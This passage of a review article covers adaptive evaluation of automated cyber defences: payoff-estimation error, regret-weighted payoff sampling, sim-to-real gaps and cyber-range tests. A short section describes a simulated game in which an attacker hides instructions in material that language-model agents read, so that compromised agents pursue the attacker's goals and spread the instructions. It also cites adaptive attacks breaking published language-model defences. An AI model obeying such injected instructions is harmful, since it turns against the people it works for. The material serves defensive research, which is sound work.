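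**The researcher should test the defence against an attacker that took no part in training.** A defence can learn to stop only the attacks it trained on. AT-rFGSM, another classifier in the malware study, trained on examples from a single method, a repeated version of the Fast Gradient Sign Method. The seven other methods succeeded against it between 68% and 99% of the time. The check fails if the reserved attacker does clearly better than the ones used in training. The researcher also shouldn't use this attacker to choose between defences, because that would select the defence that happened to do well against it.

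Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the reserved attacker may be ineffective, as the single unseen script in the study by Galinkin and colleagues may have been.

Weak attacks have also made defences look good outside malware detection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke 12 published language-model defences by adapting the attacks to them. The original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of these defences.

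### How many runs a payoff needs

A capable attacker doesn't help if the payoffs are wrong. Suppose a detector's true detection rate against some attack is 0.50. If a researcher estimates it from n independent runs, the standard error is

√(0.50 × 0.50 / n),

which is 0.05 for 100 runs. About one estimate in twenty will then be wrong by more than 0.10. With 20 policies on each side there are 400 payoffs to estimate, which takes 40,000 runs. At a minute per run, that is almost 28 days. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

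Noise also makes it hard to know when to stop adding policies. If a new attacker lowers the detection rate by 0.04, 100 runs each with the old and new attackers are too few to show the drop reliably, because the standard error of the difference is 0.07. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes 1,250 runs with each attacker.

Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) prove in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* that if the largest error in any estimated payoff is τ, an equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2τ-equilibrium of the true game, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2τ by switching strategy. The bound is 2τ because switching gains nothing in the estimated game, and the true payoff can be at most τ higher than the estimate for switching and at most τ lower for staying.

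The bound is often loose. Suppose a researcher measures every rate in the two-detector example correctly except one, estimating that B catches 0.40 of the malware altered to evade it when the true rate is 0.30. In the estimated equilibrium, the defender runs A with probability 1/3 and the attacker sends the version altered to evade A with probability 4/9. The largest error is 0.10, so the bound is 0.20, but neither side could actually gain more than 0.037. The bound gets worse as the table grows, because the largest error tends to increase with the number of payoffs. Among 400 payoffs near 0.50, each measured with 100 runs, the largest error will usually be around 0.15, which gives a bound of 0.30.

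*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) points out that, in a general-sum game, the worst equilibrium of the estimated game may be much better or much worse for the players than the worst equilibrium of the true game. A defender may therefore misjudge the worst equilibrium outcome even when the errors in the payoff table are small.

### Which errors matter

The standard bound treats every payoff as equally important. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, replace it with one that weights each error by how often the opponent uses the policy involved. Let Δᵢⱼ be the estimated payoff minus the true payoff to the defender when defence i meets attack j, and let p and q be the defender's and attacker's equilibrium probabilities. The defender can then gain at most

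max over i of Σⱼ qⱼ(−Δᵢⱼ) + Σᵢⱼ pᵢ qⱼ Δᵢⱼ,

plus any error from solving the estimated game only approximately. The first term is large when the estimates make another defence look worse than it is, and the second when they make the current mixture look better than it is. The attacker's bound has the same form. In the example with one wrong rate, the larger of the two bounds is 0.037, exactly the true exploitability.

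The formula also shows which payoffs the researcher can leave inaccurate. To check whether the defender could gain by switching, one needs the payoff of every defence against the attacks in the attacker's mixture. For the attacker, one needs the payoff of every attack against the defences in the defender's mixture. If there are n_D defences and n_A attacks, and the equilibrium uses s_D and s_A of them, the number of payoffs to simulate is

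n_D·s_A + n_A·s_D − s_D·s_A.

With 20 policies per side and two in each mixture, this requires 76 payoffs instead of 400. With ten in each mixture, it requires 300, so most of the saving disappears.

### Choosing which payoffs to simulate

The researcher doesn't know the equilibrium in advance, and so doesn't know which payoffs it will depend on. Lanier and colleagues deal with this by alternating between guessing the equilibrium and simulating the payoffs that matter most to it. They call the method regret-weighted payoff sampling:

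1. Train a small group of models on all the payoffs measured so far, including those from earlier rounds of PSRO, and use them to predict the rest. Where the models disagree, the prediction is uncertain.
2. Solve many plausible versions of the game, which takes little time because it needs no simulation, and average the equilibrium probabilities.
3. Give each unmeasured payoff a score, p̃ᵢ · q̃ⱼ · σ̂ᵢⱼ, where σ̂ᵢⱼ is the uncertainty of the prediction and p̃ᵢ and q̃ⱼ are the averaged probabilities, adjusted so that every policy keeps some weight.
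4. Simulate the payoff with the highest score, but choose one at random 15% of the time. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The random choices are there because the models can treat two policies as identical even when they perform very differently. Lanier and colleagues prove that a fixed rule that uses only the policies' descriptions and past payoffs can miss an important policy for this reason.

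They first tried the method on artificial games with known payoffs, running PSRO for 12 rounds with 256 simulation runs in total. In a game where each policy has a hidden quality score, the method reached an exploitability of 0.024, measured as a fraction of the payoff range. An older search, which starts with the policies that look closest to an equilibrium, reached 0.091. Simulating every payoff took 784 runs and reached 0.036, but the difference from 0.024 was not statistically significant.

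In Colonel Blotto, where each side divides soldiers among several battlefields, the method reached 0.082 and the older search 0.222. But simulating everything reached 0.045, so simulating less gave a worse result. Blotto's equilibrium mixes about 12 of the 21 policies on each side, and 360 of the game's 441 payoffs matter, compared with 80 in the other game.

### Results on CyGym and a network of language-model agents

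The CyGym test used six policies per side, giving 36 payoffs. The researchers supplied 25 of these at the start and let each method choose which of the other 11 to simulate. The new method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one payoff, whereas random choice and the older search needed most of the 11. The new method did about as well when it kept its predictions but chose payoffs at random, so nearly all the benefit came from the predictions.

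The other test was a new game in which the machines on the network run language-model agents. The attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, so the agent pursues the attacker's goals, sometimes while still finishing its normal work. A compromised agent can pass the instructions to other agents. The defender can inspect an agent, give it new instructions, reset it or cut it off from the network. Inspections are unreliable. The attacker can't see resets, so it has to probe agents to find out which ones it still controls.

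This game had seven policies per side, with 13 of the 49 payoffs left to simulate. The new method again reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one payoff. It needed four when it chose payoffs at random, so the scoring helped in this game too.

The tests were small, and most of the payoffs were known from the start. In the language-model game, the neural networks predicted the missing payoffs worse than a simple average, so the researchers replaced them with a simpler model that estimates how well each policy does overall. Someone using a new simulator might not know to make that change. An earlier comparison on CyGym was also less favourable, because random sampling was good enough at the lowest and highest budgets.

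On Cyberwheel, a third simulator, all the methods that simulated any payoffs did about equally well. The policies' payoffs differed by less than the noise in the runs, so the choice of which payoffs to simulate hardly mattered.

### What the certificate leaves out

In tests on artificial games, the tighter bound was on average a quarter of the standard one. But computing it requires the true payoffs, which nobody has for a real simulator, so Lanier and colleagues also provide a certificate, an upper limit on exploitability that uses only simulated payoffs. It sets every unsimulated payoff to the highest possible value for the player considering a switch, and adds an allowance for noise.

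The certificate held in all 48 test runs, but it was far too cautious to be useful. It gave limits of about 0.94 in the games with hidden quality scores and 0.52 in Blotto, while the average exploitability in each game was between 0.017 and 0.062. With only four runs per payoff, the noise allowance alone was 0.48. These are the costs of a tighter limit when 80 payoffs matter:

| Limit on exploitability | Runs per payoff | Total runs |
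|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 1,280 |
| 0.10 | 101 | 8,080 |
| 0.05 | 408 | 32,640 |

These figures assume noise of 0.10 per run. If each run ends in either detection or no detection, the noise can be as high as 0.50, which would require about 25 times as many runs to meet the same limits.

A more serious gap is that the certificate covers only the policies already in the two pools. Lanier and colleagues write in their introduction that no attacker strategy can exploit the computed defence by more than its exploitability, but they calculate that exploitability from the pools alone. In round three of the two-detector example, the pools contain both detectors, the plain attack and the version altered to evade A. With enough runs, a certificate for B would approach zero, even though an attacker outside the pool can lower the detection rate by 0.40. Simulating the same policies more times would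 never reveal that attacker, so the researcher still has to search for new ones. In the CyGym test, a certificate would have covered six attackers but not a seventh.

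## Testing whether the results hold on a real network

A certificate would apply only to the simulator that produced the payoffs, even if it covered every possible attacker. On a real network, commands fail, machines take time to restart, and staff do things that look like attacks. Researchers call the resulting difference in a policy's performance the sim-to-real gap.

### From simulators to live networks

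A simulator stores the network as data and updates it by rules. A simulated exploit changes a machine's recorded status from clean to compromised, often with some probability. An emulator runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines, so an exploit has to work against real software. A cyber range is an emulated network equipped for exercises, with monitoring tools, automated attackers and programs that imitate staff. On a live network, a mistake by the defence agent can interrupt real work.

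More realistic networks are also slower to train on. In *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) trained an attack agent on a small emulated network, where it took 7 to 20 days to learn the best attack. In a simulator built from recordings of the same network, three learning algorithms took 6 to 26 minutes on average. The emulator was slower mostly because it had to run real commands and reset the network after each practice run.

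Adaptive games multiply the time needed, because every new defence needs a newly trained attacker. The earlier PSRO example needed 200,000 practice games. Run one after another, these would take about three years at eight minutes per game, which is typical of one recent emulated network, and about 46 years at two hours per game, as on a recent cyber range. Researchers who want both sides to learn therefore mostly use abstract simulators, and those who use real software mostly settle for attackers that don't learn.

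### What the simulators leave out

Four simulators are common in this research:

| Simulator | What it represents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CyberBattleSim | An intruder moving between Windows machines after the first break-in | Detailed side effects of actions, and a matching emulator |
| Yawning Titan | A graph of machines that an attacker takes over and a defender restores | Realistic actions for either side |
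| CybORG | Machines with files, processes, user accounts and network connections | Many actions that human defenders can take |
| NetSecGame | An intruder who scans a network, exploits services, finds data and sends it out, with some chance of detection | Login delays and working exploits |

According to *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas and colleagues, 2021), the original CyberBattleSim had only a fixed defender. The review *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) suggests that Yawning Titan's designers wanted a quick way to test algorithms. Yawning Titan can show that one learning method beats another on an abstract network, but a result such as Galinkin and colleagues' "price of pessimism" isn't an estimate of a real company's losses.

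CybORG is more detailed, but *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) criticises its limited choice of defensive actions. CybORG also has an emulator that runs on Amazon's cloud, but the emulator's code is not public. Du and Kiekintveld (2026) write in *FOE-Dreamer* that no leading simulator combines login delays, real chains of exploits and realistic user traffic.

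### Two parts of the gap

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. It splits the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including its machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from turning the network into a reinforcement learning problem. The researcher must decide what the agent sees, which actions it has, how continuous time is divided into steps, and what earns a reward.

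Better software closes only the virtualisation gap. An agent may do very well in a perfect copy of a company's network if it is given a list of the compromised machines, but it can't work at the company, because no monitoring tool supplies such a list. Hicks and colleagues call this kind of information "magic" observations, and they recommend Cyberwheel's approach, which builds the agent's observations from the output of existing detection tools.

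Timing can cause similar problems, because many simulators have the attacker and defender take turns, while on a real network neither waits for the other. In Du and Kiekintveld's emulated network, isolating a machine takes less than a second and rebooting one takes two to six seconds. Their agent learned to prefer isolation when the two were otherwise equally good. If each action took one turn, the agent would have no reason to prefer the faster one, and an attacker could not learn to strike while a machine was rebooting.

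### Policies that rely on flaws in the simulator

Reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that earns a reward, including behaviour that works only because of an error in the simulator. Standen and colleagues found a likely example in their first test of CybORG, which used a network of three machines: the attacker's own, a gateway and an internal Windows server. They trained 21 agents in the simulator, and all of them learned to take over the server. One agent failed in the emulator because it never used the command that routes an attack around the firewall. It had probably learned to rely on a detail in the simulator's observations that was missing from the emulator's.

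They ran each agent ten times in the emulator, and 139 of the 210 runs succeeded, or 66%. Du and Kiekintveld cite this figure as evidence that policies trained in a simulator transfer badly. Their paper is about defence, but the figure comes from attack agents on a network with no defender. It isn't typical of individual agents either, since almost half of them succeeded every time and four never did. The network was also tiny and easy to attack, with passwords such as "raspberry". The figure is good evidence that transfer can fail, but we can't use it to predict how often a defence agent will fail on a larger network.

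It also shows how an emulator can make a defence look better than it is. With no defence in place, 34% of these attacks failed, so a defence that did nothing would have appeared to stop 34% of attacks if tested against the same agents. Tests in an emulator therefore need a control run without a defence.

Flaws in the simulator are more dangerous when both sides adapt, because training pushes each side towards anything that gives it an advantage. If the attacker finds a flaw, the defender may learn to guard against an attack that is impossible on the real network. If the defender finds one, its policy may rely on protection that doesn't exist there, and its exploitability would still look low in the simulator.

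One way to reduce such errors is to build the simulator from recordings of real software. Li and colleagues recorded what the attack agent observed before and after each action in the emulator. If C(o, a, o′) counts how often action a changed observation o into o′, their simulator uses the probability

P(o′ | o, a) = C(o, a, o′) / Σ C(o, a, x),

where the sum covers every observation x that followed the same action. Ten days of random play did not produce enough data for a useful simulator, but recordings from a full training session did. To save time, the researchers trained an agent in the emulator for 35.5 hours, until it began to improve, and then alternated between the two environments. They report that the trained agents transferred fully to the emulator.

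That experiment had one network and no defender. A game with a learning defender would need recordings of many combinations of both sides' actions. The method is also likely to undervalue attacks that nobody tried in the emulator. When the recordings don't show what an action does, the simulator uses the most likely known outcome, which for an attacker is often that nothing changes.

### Changed networks and unfamiliar attackers

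Researchers can test how fragile a policy is without leaving the simulator. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond CAGE*, did this with six defence agents they had entered in CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition run in CybORG, where one of the agents came second. All six used versions of PPO and had trained against scripted attackers. After training, the researchers changed the network by swapping four user machines, including their operating systems and the routes between them, then swapping two servers, and finally giving the attacker extra routes.

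A perfect defence scores 0, and these are the total scores:

| Defence agent | Original network | User machines swapped | Servers swapped | Extra routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several groups of models that vote | −57.1 | −166.2 | −172.3 | −71.2 |
| One group of models that vote | −58.6 | −147.2 | −183.6 | −74.1 |
| Trained on a series of settings | −69.9 | −131.9 | −132.4 | −87.6 |
| Same, with learned action summaries | −72.3 | −166.2 | −172.5 | −103.5 |
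| Tuned PPO | −73.4 | −95.2 | −165.6 | −74.3 |
| Separate models for action and target | −120.2 | −176.9 | −255.6 | −117.4 |

The agents did so badly after the swaps because each input referred to a particular machine. For example, they had learned which decoy services suited each server's operating system, and after the swap the decoys no longer matched. The added routes lowered performance much less, and Wolk and colleagues consider that change the most realistic of the three.

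The ranking changed too. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six agents, seven kept their original order when the user machines were swapped, seven reversed and one tied, so the original ranking did not predict the new one. Nine pairs kept their order when the servers were swapped, and 13 did when the attacker gained extra routes. Some of the original scores were close, so a few reversals may be due to chance. Even so, the agent that scored best on the original network only tied for fourth on the network with swapped user machines.

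All six agents still did far better than a simple rule that restores compromised machines. That rule scored −824 on the original network, and its score changed by only a few per cent on the other networks.

Wolk and colleagues also tested the agents against a scripted attacker they had not seen in training. It wasted moves by attacking machines it already controlled, and simple defences did better against it than against the original script. But five of the six trained agents did worse, by 11% to 65%. The new attacker also tried to retake machines it had lost, which the agents had never faced. This attacker did not learn, so an attacker trained against each agent might have done much more damage.

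### Defence agents on a cyber range

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a simulator and tested them on 37 virtual machines in Crate, a cyber range built by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The agents can shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network. Unlike the CAGE agents, they take as input a description of the machines and their connections, so they don't need retraining when a machine is added or removed.

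An automated tool called Lore attacked the network for two hours at a time. It followed the fastest route to a payroll machine in its "guided" setting and chose targets more randomly in its "exploratory" setting. In some runs, programs imitated staff who sent emails, opened files and logged in remotely. Two of the defence agents used reinforcement learning, and one had trained with a 1% rate of false and missed alerts. The study covered 134 runs with automated defenders, and five people also tried the task.

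These are the average costs when simulated staff were present. They combine the damage from compromised machines with the disruption from defensive actions, so a good defender has a low number:

| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Did nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Acted on every alert by a fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained without alert errors | 13,205 | 14,270 |
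| Trained with alert errors | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Of Nyberg and colleagues' two reinforcement learning agents, only the one trained with alert errors did better than the fixed rule. The other did worse than the rule in every setting, with or without simulated staff, although the paper describes the agents as better overall. Training with alert errors seems to have taught the better agent to wait. It took no action 94% of the time, compared with 85% for the other.

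Simulated staff made a large difference because their ordinary work set off false alarms. Against the guided attacker, adding them raised the better agent's cost from 3,214 to 5,812, while the cost of doing nothing hardly changed. Without staff, the agent would have looked almost as good as doing nothing, when its cost was twice as high. With staff present, attacks would have had to do about 3.4 times as much damage for the agent to be worth using against this attacker.

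Ordinary users also affect what an adaptive attacker can do. In Dritsoula and colleagues' game, the attacker's best strategy was to copy normal behaviour, which is impossible on a network without users. In an example from Du and Kiekintveld, an administrator's routine health check looks the same as an intruder's scan. If the simulation leaves out such users, a defender can treat every scan as an attack, and a trained attacker will learn to avoid scanning even though it might scan freely on a real network.

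The cyber range test is the most realistic test of trained defence agents described here, but its attacker, Lore, did not adapt to them. Lore chooses its moves using machine learning models and rules, and nobody retrained it against each defender. The human results are only a rough guide, since three people faced one attacker and two faced the other.

### Moving an attacker to another simulator

An attacker trained in one simulator usually can't work in another, because the two simulators use different observations and actions. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) built a translator between simulators. It converts what the attacker observes into a common description, based on the stages of an attack, and converts the attacker's choice into an action available in the new simulator. A neural network can then adjust the description so that situations in the two simulators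 look more alike.

They trained attackers in Cyberwheel and tested them in NetSecGame without further training:

| Method | Wins in Cyberwheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translator | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translator and neural network | 60.5% | 45.2% |

An attacker acting at random won 0.2% of the time in NetSecGame, so the trained attacker kept much of its skill there. Saika and colleagues emphasise that the neural network reduced the gap between the two simulators by 70%. But the gap shrank because the attacker got worse in Cyberwheel, and its win rate in NetSecGame did not improve. The neural network was much more useful in CyberBattleSim, whose observations differ more from Cyberwheel's. The attacker won none of its runs there with the translator alone, and all 20 with the neural network added.

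The evidence for transfer to real software is much weaker. The researchers found that transferred attackers and an attacker in an emulator chose each type of action in similar proportions. This doesn't show that the attackers were equally effective, because one attacker could scan and exploit as often as another but always pick the wrong machine. The researchers left full tests in the emulator to future work.

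### Training in the emulated network

Du and Kiekintveld avoid transfer from a simulator by training the defender directly on an emulated network. The "operational network" in their paper consists of eight virtual machines running real services, with simulated staff and attackers. Each practice run lasts about eight minutes, and resetting the machines takes another 35 to 90 seconds. With eight copies of the network, three days of training allow at most about 4,100 runs.

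Their method, FOE-Dreamer, makes up for the small number of runs by learning to predict what happens on the network and then practising on its own predictions. It models the effects of the defender's actions separately from the activity of ordinary users, and also predicts the attacker's next move. The researchers tested it against a cautious attacker, which leaves a machine when it suspects a trap, and an opportunistic one, which often carries on. Both follow fixed scripts. These are the average losses:

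| Defence | Cautious attacker | Opportunistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
| FOE-Dreamer without the two extra parts | 78 | 58 |
| Rainbow, a form of deep Q-learning | 102 | 76 |
| Rules based on expert practice | 138 | 88 |
| No defence | 178 | 285 |

The results for each trained defence are averaged over five training runs, and the differences between FOE-Dreamer and Rainbow are larger than the variation between runs. Three days is therefore enough to train a useful defender on real software, at least on a small network. However, the defender was trained and tested on the same network against the same two scripts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy would work on another network or against other attacks.

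A company would also have trouble copying the training method, because FOE-Dreamer learns to predict the attacker from a record of the attacker's true actions, which an emulator can supply but a live network can't. Rainbow did not have this record, but the simplified version beat Rainbow without it, so the record doesn't explain all of FOE-Dreamer's advantage over Rainbow.

### A validation procedure

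These experiments suggest a way to test an adaptive defence without running the whole game on real software. The researcher takes a few of the best computed defences and adds two simple ones, a fixed rule and doing nothing.

1. **Test in a second simulator.** A different team should have built it, so that it is less likely to share the first simulator's errors. The researcher translates the defences' observations and actions, then trains new attackers there against each defence. Reusing the old attackers could make a defence look strong just because the attackers transferred badly.
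2. **Test in an emulator with simulated staff.** The attackers first run without a defence, to check that their attacks work. They then continue training against each defence, which stays fixed. If the attacker alters traffic to evade a detector, the emulator should send that traffic and check that the attack still does harm.
3. **Test against human red teams.** These are specialists hired to break in. They should know how the defence works and have time to change their approach after a failure. Human tests are too expensive to give precise success rates, but one successful break-in can reveal an attack that the simulated attackers missed. The researcher can add that attack to the game and compute the defence again.

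The second step need not be too slow. Training one new attacker against each of five defences would take about 15 days on similar equipment if each attacker learned as quickly as FOE-Dreamer's defender. Researchers should check the individual actions first, because an exploit that works only in the simulator can distort every later result.

At each step, the researcher should rank the defences by how well they do against the strongest attacker found. Scores from two simulators may use different units, but the rankings are comparable. A simple measure is Kendall's tau,

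τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

The rank correlation τ is 1 if two rankings agree and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the six CAGE agents, τ is 0 between the ranking on the original network and the ranking after swapping the user machines. Differences smaller than the measurement error shouldn't count as reversals.

A defence can rank above its rivals without being worth using, so the scores still matter. On the Swedish cyber range, the three automated defenders that took action ranked in the same order against both attackers when staff were present. The best of them beat doing nothing against the exploratory attacker but not against the guided one. If a ranking changes, the researcher should look for the cause before choosing a defence. The cause may be an error in the simulator, or the two networks may need different defences.

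### Which tests have included an adaptive attacker

Researchers have carried out parts of this procedure, but rarely with an attacker that learns. Saika and colleagues moved trained attackers to a second simulator, but did not retrain them against a learned defence there. Miles reported results from two simulators, with attackers trained against the defence in each. This tests the training method in both simulators, but not whether a defence computed in one works in the other.

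In emulation, Standen and colleagues tested trained attackers without a defender, as did Li and colleagues. Nyberg and colleagues, and Du and Kiekintveld, tested trained defenders against attackers that did not learn from them. Researchers in a British defence programme moved an agent from the PrimAITE simulator to a system with virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues describe this as a partial success that took a lot of engineering, but give no figures.

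Work by Kim Hammar and Rolf Stadler comes closest to the second step. They built a simulator from measurements of an emulated network and used it to compute responses to "dynamic" attackers, who adapt to the defence. They then tested those responses in the emulator. The attacker in the *Synthetic APTs* experiments also faced real software and could change its approach during an intrusion, but it was a language model following instructions and had not been trained against the defender.

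None of these studies had a human red team attack a computed defence. The people on the Swedish cyber range were defenders. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues took only recorded traffic from the Locked Shields exercise, so its human attackers could not respond to the trained detector.
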